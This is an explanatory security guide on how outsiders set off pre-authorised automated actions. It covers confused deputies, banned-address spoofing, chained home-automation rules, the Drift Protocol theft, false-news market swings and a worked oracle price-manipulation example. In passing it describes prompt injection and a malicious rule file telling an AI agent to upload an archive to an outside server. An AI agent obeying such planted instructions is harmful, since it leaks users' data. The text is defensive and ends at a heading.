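# Pre-authorised actions in automated decision systems: how outsiders set them off, and how to limit the damage

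## What a pre-authorised action is and why outsiders can exploit it

A pre-authorised action is one that an automated system takes as soon as a condition is met, under an approval that a person gave earlier. For example, a bank pays an electricity bill when the supplier requests the money, and a firewall, the software that filters traffic into a network, blocks a computer after repeated failed logins. Nobody reviews the individual payment or block before it happens. The route from condition to action is a pre-authorised pathway. The approval behind it is a standing permission, which covers all future actions of a given kind until it expires or someone withdraws it.

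The term is well established in IT management. *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's guide to changing its IT systems, describes "standard" changes as pre-authorised. These are routine, low-risk changes that follow a documented procedure and need no new assessment each time.

### Approval comes first, execution later

In *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?*, the privacy managers Kiril Kalev and Danica Vranjanin argue that the European Union's restrictions on fully automated decisions should not apply when a machine only carries out a fixed rule. Their example is a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. A machine turns the European customer away, but people made that decision when they wrote the rule. Not all regulators agree. Saxony's data protection commissioner has treated the automated filtering of job applicants as automated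 decision-making even where people set the criteria beforehand.

The distinction matters for security, whatever its legal merits. The person who approves a rule judges a class of cases, usually with ordinary examples in mind, and does not see the events that will later meet its condition. Months may pass between approval and execution, and in that time other people can learn the rule. Kalev and Vranjanin also raise the case of an input error so obvious that any reasonable person would have caught it. A person present at execution might catch such an error, but a system that only tests the condition will not.

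### The four parts of a pathway

Every pathway has a trigger, an authority and an action. The trigger is the condition that sets the pathway off, and the authority is the standing permission to act together with the access needed to use it. Most pathways also have limits on how large, frequent or lasting the action can be.

| Pathway | Trigger | Authority | Action | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
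| Direct debit | A named organisation asks for a payment | The customer's instruction to the bank | The bank moves money out of the account | Advance notice, cancellation, refund of errors |
| Trading algorithm | A market price reaches a set level | The firm's approval of the strategy, and its trading account | The program sends orders to buy or sell | Largest order, largest daily loss |
| Automatic network block | One address produces repeated failed logins | The administrator's settings, and the right to change firewall rules | The firewall rejects that address | Length of the ban, list of exempt addresses |
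| AI agent with permitted commands | The agent proposes a command that matches a saved rule | The user's rule, and the user's own access to the machine | The command runs | Rules that forbid a command or require a fresh approval |

A customer approves a direct debit once. Bacs, which runs the British scheme, describes this instruction as permission for a named organisation to collect varying amounts on variable dates. Most of the customer's protection comes from the scheme's rules. Under the Direct Debit Guarantee, the organisation normally gives ten working days' notice of a change, and the bank refunds an error in full and immediately. The scheme also controls who can set off a collection, since an organisation must pass strict financial vetting before it may collect directly.

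The other pathways in the table have no such gatekeeper. A simple trading algorithm might sell a holding once its price falls to a level the firm chose that morning, and every other trader helps set the market price. Fail2ban, a free program that reads a computer's logs and bans suspicious addresses, reacts to login attempts, which anyone on the internet can make. A sample configuration in ArchWiki's volunteer-written *Fail2ban* page bans an address for two weeks after five failed logins within a day, and exempts only addresses the administrator has listed.

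An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user before it runs most commands that could change something, at least in its manual mode. The user can approve a command and choose not to be asked again about commands of that form. According to Anthropic's documentation, this choice can save a rule for all future sessions in the same project. The surrounding program enforces the rules, so the model cannot override them. It checks prohibitions first, then rules that require asking the user, then permissions, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad prohibition.

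Standing permissions of this kind tend to be broader than the task that prompted them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule permitting shell commands by June 2026. About 5% permitted any command, and another 43% permitted general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which in practice is nearly as broad. The newer automatic mode, in which a second program reviews each action, does not apply these very broad rules.

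### Why organisations accept them

The simplest reason to pre-authorise an action is that some emergencies end before a person can respond. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers flood a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. In its threat report for the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million such network-level attacks that its systems stopped without human involvement, or about 8,200 an hour. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes. Its report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) described record-size attacks that lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare sells automatic protection and so has an interest in the conclusion, but no staff could assess a new attack every 0.44 seconds, the average rate in the third quarter.

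Speed matters outside emergencies too. A sell order that waits for a manager's signature goes out at whatever the price is by then. Review can also become a formality when the volume is high. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and suggests that many click through by reflex. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Still, an organisation with a similar approval rate might conclude that individual approval takes time and stops very little.

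### The system checks the trigger, not who caused it

Pre-authorising an action assumes that the trigger will mean what the approver took it to mean. But the system usually checks only whether the trigger condition holds, not who made it hold or why. An outsider can exploit this. An outsider is a person or program that has no right to order the action but has some influence over a trigger input, which is any data the system reads to decide whether the trigger has occurred.

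Fail2ban is an example. ArchWiki warns that an attacker who knows someone's network address can get the owner banned by sending traffic with that address forged as its source. The attacker doesn't need access to the firewall, because the administrator's own rule imposes the ban. The trick is harder where a login needs a two-way exchange, because the replies go to the real owner.

Besides forging data, an outsider can make the condition come true. Someone who sells enough shares to push a price down has caused a real fall, so several price feeds will agree when a trading program compares them. Better data therefore protects against false triggers but does little about real ones caused deliberately.

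*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that an adversary can exploit an AI agent by manipulating the inputs that trigger its delegated actions, without tampering with the agent itself. The outcome may fall within the permissions the organisation granted but defeat their purpose. In one example, an attacker shapes the signals a defensive agent reads so that it blocks a legitimate service. The paper's scenarios are constructed, so they don't show how often such attacks occur. The *Activation Triggers* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a security catalogue, describes a preparatory step in which adversaries look for the incoming emails, new documents or other events that set an agent to work.

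### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy, gave computer security a name for a closely related problem. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record statistics there on how customers used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file in which the compiler should put debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging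 output replaced the billing records.

The compiler used its own permission to access that file on behalf of the customer, who had none. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could be limited to writing in the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could reject the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. In any pathway,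 a sound rule can become dangerous because someone elsewhere has widened the authority behind it.

He argues that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He proposes using a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to write to the billing records would not have a token for them.

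*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, puts the idea formally. Take a user U, a deputy D and a privilege p, where p is the right to perform some operation on some object. A confused deputy occurs when

1. U does not hold p,
2. D holds p,
3. U sends D a request, and
4. D exercises p as a consequence of that request.

Read literally, these four conditions cover too much. Whenever an ordinary customer ran Hardy's compiler, it wrote to the statistics file, which the customer had no right to alter. This met all four conditions, yet it was what Tymshare wanted. The conditions leave out intention. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in systems of several AI agents, includes it by specifying that the agent has the authority but nobody intended this use of it. Intention is also the hardest element for a machine to check. Many pathways exist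 so that people without authority can set them off, and it is hard for the designer to separate the uses the approver wanted from unwanted ones that look the same.

In Hardy's case, the customer sent the compiler a request, and a request can carry a token. But a fact about the world, such as a fall in a share price, can also trigger a pre-authorised action. Someone who pushes the price down sends no request to the trading programs that react to it, and no token could certify that the price fell for an honest reason. For these triggers, designers have to rely more on other protections, such as hard limits that the acting program cannot override and actions that someone can undo afterwards.

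Language models have the same problem even when there is a request to inspect. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no built-in separation between instructions and data.

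### How this differs from breaking in

An ordinary intruder must gain authority before giving orders, by stealing a password, exploiting a software flaw or copying the digital token that identifies a program. Somebody who exploits a pre-authorised action can skip that step, because the system already has the authority and will use it when the trigger conditions are met. *Delegation Without Trust* accordingly lists credential theft and the confused deputy as separate threats.

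Many familiar defences, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates, therefore don't address the problem, because they make authority harder to steal and the outsider here doesn't steal it. Checking identity more carefully may not help either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may take that action for that person. Misuse is also harder to investigate. A break-in may leave an unfamiliar login or an altered file, but an exploited pre-authorised action can leave a log of valid operations by the right program under the right permission.

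Setting off a pre-authorised action can also involve a break-in. An attacker might break into a weather station to falsify the readings that trigger an insurance payment. But the intrusion then happens at the weather station, which another company may run, so the insurer's own security has nothing to detect.

### A retailer that refunds without review

A hypothetical retailer's system refunds customers up to $200 each without human review. It handles 500 genuine refunds a day, averaging $40 each, for a total of $20,000. Human review would cost $6 per refund.

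The trigger is a customer's claim that meets the retailer's conditions. The authority is the managers' approval of the refund rule, together with the system's access to the company's money. The action is a payment, and the limit is $200 per refund, which does not by itself restrict how many refunds the system pays in a day.

Customers have no right to order payments from the retailer's account, but the refund pathway exists so that their claims can trigger them. The system can confirm that an order exists and that the amount matches, but it cannot check whether the parcel arrived broken, so a claim can be correct in every field and still be false. *AIRGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents do, gives the similar example of an email address that is valid and appears in a document the agent has read, but belongs to someone who should receive nothing.

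The system handles 500 genuine refunds a day, not counting any false claims. While false claims are rare, spending $6 to check a typical $40 refund looks like poor value, and the managers who approved the rule may well have reasoned that way. But their reasoning depends on how many people try to cheat, and that number can change once outsiders learn that the system pays claims without checking them.

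## Listing every action that can run without a fresh approval

Pathways have to be found before they can be limited, so the first job is an inventory with one row for each pre-authorised pathway. The search should start with every account, key and password that can move money, change access or alter records, and identify which programs use each one without asking anyone. This is safer than starting with written policies, which leave out whatever staff set up informally. Each row should record six things.

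1. **The trigger**, as the system tests it. A rule "for damaged parcels" may only test whether the customer chose "damaged" from a menu.
2. **Each trigger input, and everyone who can write to it.** This includes people who can change the underlying fact, such as a share price, as well as those who can change the data.
3. **The authority used.**
4. **The largest possible effect**, which is the most the rule allows before something stops it. The usual effect is irrelevant here.
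5. **The expiry date.** If there is none, write "none".
6. **Who can change the rule**, including its conditions and limits.

The inventory should also include approvals that have been given but not yet used, such as a scheduled payment, a signed order awaiting release or a saved choice not to be asked again.

The retailer's refund pathway would look like this:

| Item | Refund pathway |
|---|---|
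| Trigger | A claim for $200 or less that meets the refund conditions |
| Trigger inputs, and who can write to them | Order record: the shop's software, when a customer buys something. Amount: the customer, though the system checks it against the order. Description of the problem: the customer, with no check |
| Authority | The managers' approval of the refund rule, and the system's access to the company's money |
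| Largest possible effect | $200 per refund, with no daily maximum |
| Expiry date | None |
| Who can change the rule | The managers, and any staff who can edit the refund system's settings |

The fourth entry is the most worrying. If 500 customers each claimed the full $200, the retailer would pay $100,000 in a day, five times the usual $20,000, and nothing in the rule would stop further claims. The last entry is also worth checking, because the staff who can edit the settings may well outnumber the managers who approved the rule.

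### How one broad rule can outweigh many narrow ones

Counting rules says little about how much a system may do. An action can run unasked if any one rule permits it, so what matters is everything the rules cover between them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, a study of permissions for AI programming agents, express this as a union of sets. In simplified notation,

A = B ∪ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

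where A is the set of operations the agent may carry out, B is the set it may carry out anyway, and each P is the set that one permission adds. Where the system also has prohibitions, or rules that require asking the user, as Claude Code does, those operations come out of the total.

Suppose a programmer lets an agent run `git status` without asking. Git records successive versions of a project's files, and this command only reports which files have changed. The programmer then permits every command whose first word is `git`. The new rule looks similar in a settings file, but it also covers Git commands that delete files or overwrite colleagues' work on a shared server. Twenty rules for individual Git commands could permit less than this one rule. Deleting those twenty would change nothing while the broad rule remains, because it permits the same commands.

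A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is broader still. A review of the inventory should begin with the broadest rules, because removing old, narrow permissions may shorten the list considerably without reducing what the agent can do.

### Testing which permissions the work needs

Shi and colleagues propose finding permissions that a job does not require by removing one and checking whether the job still gets done. They apply this test to rule files, which hold a software project's instructions for AI agents, such as how to build and test the code. An attacker who can edit a rule file can add a request unrelated to the programmer's task.

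In the main example, a programmer asks an agent to rename a function. The project's rule file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer tool and to connect to the server. The agent first does the task with all three permissions. It then repeats the task from scratch three times, each time with a different permission missing. The upload instruction stays in the file for every run, so only the agent's access changes. With n permissions, the method needs n + 1 runs.

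The test counts a permission as unnecessary for the task if

- the result passes the functional tests when the agent has every permission,
- the result also passes when that permission is missing, and
- removing the permission really did reduce what the agent could do.

The last condition covers overlapping permissions. If the agent may read a whole folder, withdrawing its permission to read one file in that folder has no effect, so a successful run afterwards doesn't show whether the agent needed the file.

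The method found at least one unnecessary permission in all 314 malicious rule files tested and in 3 of 85 harmless ones, averaging 44 seconds and 22 cents per file. The detection counts are per file, so they can't be used to work out what share of requested permissions was unnecessary. The test also used the same simple renaming task for every file. A malicious request is almost certain to be unnecessary for that task, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The low figure for harmless files also needs careful interpretation, because the agent could already edit the project and use ordinary development tools. Requests for those permissions therefore added no access that the test could remove.

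An organisation could apply the same idea to other inventories by withdrawing one permission in a test copy of a system, replaying a month of ordinary work and seeing what fails. But a month may not include the annual accounts or an emergency, and a permission needed only then would look unnecessary. Shi and colleagues also note that an agent with two editing tools can manage without either one, but may not manage without both. Each removal therefore needs to be tested together with the removals already made.

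### When one action sets off another

Rules chain when one rule's action triggers another. Two individually sensible rules can then give outsiders a power that neither approver meant to grant.

*SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) studied such chains in home automation, using rules that people had published on IFTTT, a service that connects devices and online accounts through "if this, then that" rules. One rule turned incoming emails into calendar events. Another sent recurring payments when a calendar event had a particular format. If someone used both, almost any stranger could collect money from them by sending a suitable email. The paper has no data on whether anyone used both, so its examples show that such chains are possible but not how common they are.

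They also constructed a home with ten devices and 12 rules. The owner wants a recording of everyone who comes in or out. When the owner's car is near, the camera turns on, and the door unlocks once the camera is running. When the car leaves, the door locks, which turns off the outside light, which turns off the camera. An attacker controls the car's location sensor and the outside light, but neither the lock nor the camera. The attacker makes the car appear to be home, so the camera starts and the door unlocks. The attacker then makes the light appear to be off, which stops the camera and leaves the door unlocked with nothing recording it.

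The program SafeChain searches for such sequences automatically. It represents the home as a finite state machine, which is a set of possible states and the moves between them. Each state gives every device a value, such as "door locked, camera on, 28 degrees". Rules and changes in the surroundings, within a predicted range, move the home from one state to another. A device under the attacker's control can take any value at any time. The owner names a forbidden state, such as an unlocked door with the camera off, and the program checks whether any series of moves leads there. It also looks for information leaks, such as a light visible from the street that shows whether anyone is home.

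The number of states makes this difficult. One real home in Hsu and colleagues' data had 85 devices. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be 2⁸⁵ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁵. SafeChain therefore treats values as the same if they set off the same actions, which in the example reduces eleven temperatures to four groups, and it ignores devices that cannot affect the forbidden state. They report that it could check 300 rules within a second, while a search without these shortcuts could take over 15 minutes. They found no false alarms under their assumptions. SafeChain also needs a list of the devices an attacker might control. The list can come from public databases of known flaws, or the owner can choose the devices that most need protection and SafeChain will treat all the others as vulnerable.

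In a small inventory, a person can look for chains by hand, listing the data that each row's action changes and checking whether the other rows use those data as trigger inputs. Where they match, everyone who can set off the first pathway can also influence the second. For example, the retailer's system might write off an item whenever it refunds a damaged one, while another rule orders more stock when the count runs low. Customers who claim damage could then make the retailer buy goods, although the purchasing rule doesn't refer to customers.

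This check relies on each rule having a known effect. An AI agent that chooses its own commands can use the result of one permitted action in any other permitted action, so it is safer to assume that all of them can be chained.

### The Drift Protocol theft

In April 2026, thieves took most of the money held by Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people traded with borrowed funds. Its software made loans and paid withdrawals automatically, under rules that an administrator could change. A five-member Security Council controlled the administrator's powers, and any two members could approve an action. The thieves obtained approvals from two members and used them later.

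A signed Solana transaction normally expires if nobody submits it within about 90 seconds. Solana's *Durable nonces* describes an exception for people who need to sign offline or submit later. Such a transaction relies on a stored value, the durable nonce, and remains valid until someone changes that value. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), signers cannot withdraw a signature on their own; whoever controls the nonce has to change it.

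The preparation took about six months. According to *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026), which draws on Drift's disclosures, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences from autumn 2025. They deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange and held working sessions with staff. One contributor opened the group's code repository, which ran hidden code, and another installed the group's test version of a wallet app. Choudhury thinks these two actions probably gave the attackers the access or information they needed to reach the signers.

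On 23 March the attackers set up four durable nonce accounts, two of them linked to council members. The members had signed transactions that seemed routine but secretly authorised administrative actions, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026). Drift's first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), refers to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" and reports no sign that anyone had stolen the members' secret keys.

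Four days later Drift moved to a new council because of a change in membership. Hypernative (2026), a security company, reports that only one of the five signers carried over. The move invalidated the signatures the attackers had collected. But it also removed the delay, typically 24 to 72 hours according to Choudhury, between approving an administrative action and carrying it out. By 30 March the attackers again had what they needed from two of the five signers.

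On 1 April, Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, the attackers submitted two of the signed transactions. The first proposed handing over administrative control and recorded one approval. The second, moments later, recorded the other approval and completed the handover.

The attackers could now rewrite the exchange's rules. They made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as security for loans, take the token's price from a source they controlled, and raise its withdrawal limits so high that they had no effect. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) found that the attackers made all of these changes in one transaction. They then borrowed real assets against the token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Drift paused the exchange at 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover.

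BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, based on withdrawals to the attackers' account. Drift's later itemised list of stolen assets totalled $295.7 million, and its recovery plan (Drift, 2026) put users' losses at $295.4 million. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant, the security company it had hired, attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group. Earlier accounts had named a different North Korean group.

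Several firms had audited Drift's code, and c4lvin points out that the code worked as they had verified. But the audits did not cover how people held and used administrative authority. An inventory would have covered this, with a row for replacing the administrator that listed two signatures as the trigger, every customer's money as the largest possible effect, and no expiry date for any approval that used a durable nonce.

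### Expiry, legible approvals and re-approval

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken approval stays dangerous. If Drift's signers had used ordinary transactions, the attackers would have had about 90 seconds to submit each one. This might not have prevented the theft, because a first approval could have sat on the public ledger until the second arrived. But the other members could have seen it on the ledger. Instead, the attackers kept the signed transactions to themselves until the last minute.

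For a single action, the approval should last slightly longer than the longest legitimate wait between signing and use. A standing rule such as the retailer's needs a review date, and somebody has to decide what happens if that date passes unnoticed. If every refund then went to a person, reviewing 500 a day at $6 each would cost $3,000 daily until the managers renewed the rule. The retailer may accept that cost, or may prefer to send a reminder a month before the review date. The rule should not renew automatically, because the review date would then have no effect.

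Short expiry can also interfere with other precautions, such as signing with keys kept offline. Custodians, companies that hold cryptocurrency for others, use durable nonces when they sign this way. Drift has said it will disable the feature for its own signers. Brooks (2026) reports in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* that Solana's developers are considering removing it for everyone, but not before May 2027 and only once a replacement exists.

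The person giving an approval should also be able to see what it will allow. Drift plans to make signers use dedicated devices and check each transaction's content outside the program that asks for the signature. The separate check guards against a compromised program that displays one transaction and submits another for signing. Choudhury, whose company sells such tools, recommends simulating a transaction first so that signers see its effects.

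The same principle applies to routine approvals. A button marked "don't ask again" could state that the agent may run every command beginning with `git` in this project until the user withdraws permission. The retailer's managers approved refunds of up to $200. If the form had stated that this covered any number of such refunds, indefinitely, one of them might have wanted a daily maximum. Clear wording does little for people who approve by reflex, so it works best where approvals are few and important.

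Drift's change of council shows that re-approval is useful but can fall short. The change cancelled the old signatures, so the attackers lost their first set of approvals. They replaced them within days, and BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped them, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during a handover. The new council's settings also lacked a delay that might have exposed the next attempt. A review after such a change should therefore cover the whole row, including its limits, as well as the approvers' names.

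An action can become riskier without any change to its rule. Hardy's compiler became dangerous when Tymshare gave it wider access, with its code unchanged. Similarly, if the retailer began taking claims through a partner's website, the partner could write to a trigger input that only customers could write to before. Either change should cancel the old approval until someone has reviewed the row again.

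Changes to limits need particular care, because whoever can raise a limit can usually get past it. c4lvin argues that Drift's software should have capped how much a newly listed token could count as collateral, or imposed a separate delay on raising that figure. Either safeguard would have stopped the attackers from removing every protection in one transaction, even after they had taken over as administrator.

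## False news, moved prices and false claims as triggers

An inventory of trigger inputs shows who can write to each one. Outsiders with that power can spread a false report, trade until a price moves, or submit a claim that meets every formal condition. The usual defences are to consult independent sources, average prices over time, authenticate senders and wait for confirmation. Most of these delay the action, which is a drawback when it was pre-authorised for speed.

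### False reports

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes. According to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, Reuters estimated that S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value. The AP and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. Investors who held their shares lost nothing, but those who sold during the fall may have sold too cheaply.

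Nobody outside the trading firms knows how much of the fall algorithms caused. Shane Shook, a security investigator, told KQED that trading programs scan news feeds for alarming combinations of words, such as "White House", "bomb" and "fire", and trade without human intervention. The tweet contained neither "bomb" nor "fire", so he was probably describing how such programs work in general. Tero Karppi, a media researcher who studied the crash, says in R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015) that it is almost impossible to know what particular algorithms do, because firms keep them secret. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* puts some of the blame on human traders. The fall was fast enough that algorithms plausibly played a large role, but its speed is only indirect evidence.

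A rule that sells shares once their price drops to a set level could have reacted to the fall itself, which was real by then, without any input from the news. A false report can therefore set off pre-authorised actions that don't use news as a trigger, and checking the news feed more carefully would not prevent this.

A false report in 2025 moved prices much further, with no sign of a hacked account. On the morning of 7 April, with markets falling because of new US tariffs, a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false*, reconstructs what followed for the fact-checking site PolitiFact:

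- **10:09 a.m.** Share prices began to climb.
- **10:11.** An X account with nearly 700 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.
- **10:13.** An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim. CNBC, a financial news channel, then put it on screen, and Reuters published a story crediting CNBC.
- **10:33.** CNBC reported that the White House had called the claim fake news.

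Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) puts the swing at $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading. As in 2013, it remains unclear how much of the movement came from trading programs. The origin of the headline is also unclear, because prices started rising two minutes before the first known post.

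#### Why two sources that copy each other count as one

A trading program that waited for two established news organisations to agree would have acted on the false claim in 2025, since CNBC and Reuters both carried it. Reuters had taken the claim from CNBC, so its story added no new evidence.

The chance that two sources are both wrong is the chance that the first is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. Suppose each source is wrong about a certain kind of event 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000. If the second always copies the first, both will be wrong 1 time in 100, as if there were only one source. Even if the second copies the first only half the time and otherwise checks for itself, both will be wrong about 1 time in 200.

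Price movements can also seem to confirm a false report. The owner of the larger X account told The Wall Street Journal that the headline had seemed credible partly because the market was moving, according to Czopek. But the headline may have caused that movement. A program makes the same mistake if it treats a sudden price change as confirmation of a news report.

Designers can deal with some of this in advance by recording where each feed gets its information and counting feeds with a common supplier as one. This adds no delay when the trigger arrives, but it fails when a normally independent newsroom copies a rival under pressure, as Reuters did. Tracing each report to its origin is safer but slower, and in this case fact-checkers could not find the origin even afterwards.

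#### Authenticated senders and waiting

The 2013 tweet came from the agency's real account, so a program that checked the sender would have accepted it. Authentication cannot establish who was using an account or whether a message is true. The Conversation recommends two-factor login, which requires a code from a separate device as well as a password. This would have made the account harder to hijack, but the news agency and Twitter would have had to adopt it, and a trading firm that relied on the account could not have done so itself. X's blue badge is an even weaker check because it is a paid feature, and the small account that posted the tariff claim had one.

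Digital signatures protect a data feed against alteration in transit. The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* asserts that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected signs of subtly altered data and market signals. The details remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge the claim. Signatures would have helped only if someone altered the data after it left its source.

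Waiting would have worked better in both cases. In 2025 the denial came 22 minutes after the first known post, so a program that waited half an hour would have received it in time. The program also needs a rule for what to do if there is no news by then. "Act unless someone denies it" works only if a denial arrives quickly, and an outsider may be able to choose a moment when officials are slow to respond. "Act only when the White House confirms it" is safer, and a program following that rule would still have acted on 9 April, when Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

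How much an organisation loses by waiting to confirm a report depends on what the action is for. A pension fund can probably wait half an hour before rearranging its investments. For a firm that earns its money by trading first, the opportunity may last a fraction of a second, according to The Conversation, and waiting long enough to check the report would remove the profit. That firm is better off limiting how much it trades on an unconfirmed report.

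### Moved prices

Some lending programs on blockchains make loans without any human decision. They are smart contracts, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes as blockchain programs that can hold assets and send them out automatically. Smart contracts can obtain outside data through services called oracles.

A borrower deposits tokens as security for a loan (collateral). The program reads the token's current price, multiplies it by the number of tokens and lends up to a fixed share of the result, called the loan-to-value ratio. It doesn't need to identify the borrower. If the ratio is 50%, a borrower who disappears with a $50 loan leaves behind $100 of tokens, so the borrower has no reason to default as long as the price is accurate.

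#### A worked example

Suppose the program reads the price from a trading pool, which is itself a program. The pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and anyone can swap one for the other. The price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens, or $100. The pool sets the terms of each trade so that the two holdings, multiplied together, always make the same number:

1,000 × 100,000 = 100,000,000

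Someone now spends $100,000 on tokens. The pool then holds $200,000, so it must hold 500 tokens to keep the product constant, and the buyer receives the other 500.

| | Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| After the purchase | 500 | $200,000 | $400 |
| After the buyer sells the tokens back | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |

The price quadruples because the purchase doubles the dollars and halves the tokens.

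The buyer also owns 5,000 other tokens, which would sell elsewhere for $100 each, or $500,000 in total. The lending program accepts these as collateral, values them at $400 each, or $2 million, and lends the buyer half of that, $1 million. The buyer then sells the 500 purchased tokens back to the pool for $100,000, which recovers the cost of moving the price if there are no fees and nobody else has traded in the meantime. The buyer never repays the loan, keeping the $1 million and losing the $500,000 of collateral, for a gain of $500,000 at the expense of whoever supplied the money.

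In general, default pays when

loan-to-value ratio × false price > true price.

At a ratio of 50%, the false price must be more than twice the true one. Doubling the price in this pool takes only about $41,400. A lower ratio would help but would give honest borrowers smaller loans for the same collateral.

A cap of $300,000 on all lending against the token would reduce the gain. At the false price each token supports a $200 loan, so the borrower needs 1,500 tokens, worth $150,000, to reach the cap, and the best gain is $150,000. The borrower could gain more by spending $300,000 on tokens to push the price up to $1,600. Then 375 tokens, worth $37,500, would be enough to reach the cap, for a gain of $262,500. However high the price goes, the gain can't exceed $300,000. The cap must cover all accounts together, or the borrower will open more of them.

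The example assumes that other buyers would pay $100 each for 5,000 tokens. If this pool were the only market, selling them all into it would bring in $83,333, because each sale lowers the price of the next. Even a loan of $250,000 based on an unmanipulated price would exceed what the lender could recover. A program that multiplies the latest price by the number of tokens can therefore lend too much against a thinly traded token even when nobody has manipulated the price.

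#### Averaging the price

The program could use the average price over the last 30 minutes, taking one reading a minute. If the attacker holds the price at $400 for one minute, the average is only $110. The attacker can then borrow $275,000 against the 5,000 tokens, which is less than they are worth, so defaulting loses money. The attacker must hold the price at $400 for ten minutes to bring the average to $200, where defaulting breaks even. During that time other people can sell tokens into the pool at the inflated price, and the attacker has to keep buying to hold the price up.

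One reading can still distort an average if it is extreme enough. One minute at $3,100 would also raise the average to $200. An attacker would need about $457,000 to push the price that high, and might recover most of it. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, would barely move unless the attacker controlled about half of them.

Averaging also delays the program's response to real price changes, and borrowers can exploit the delay. Suppose the token's price really falls from $100 to $30. Five minutes later, the 30-minute average is still about $88, so the program lends $44 against each token. Anyone can then buy tokens for $30, borrow $44 against each and default.

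Lending against the lower of the current price and the average avoids both problems for new loans. Lending programs also automatically sell the collateral behind existing loans when its value falls too far. The rule is less suitable for triggering these sales, because an attacker could briefly push the price down and force unnecessary ones.

#### Comparing several markets

If the program takes the median price from three markets, an attacker has to move the price in two of them. Using the median adds little delay and makes the attack more expensive, unless all three markets are small. But the markets are not fully independent. When a token's price rises in one market, traders buy it in another and sell it in the first, which brings the prices together. Their selling makes it harder for the attacker to keep the price up, but their buying can spread some of the increase to markets where the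 attacker bought nothing.

A digital signature on the price doesn't help in the worked example, because the market really did show $400. It would help against a false source, such as the one the Drift thieves controlled, as long as nobody could change which source the program trusted.

### Mango Markets

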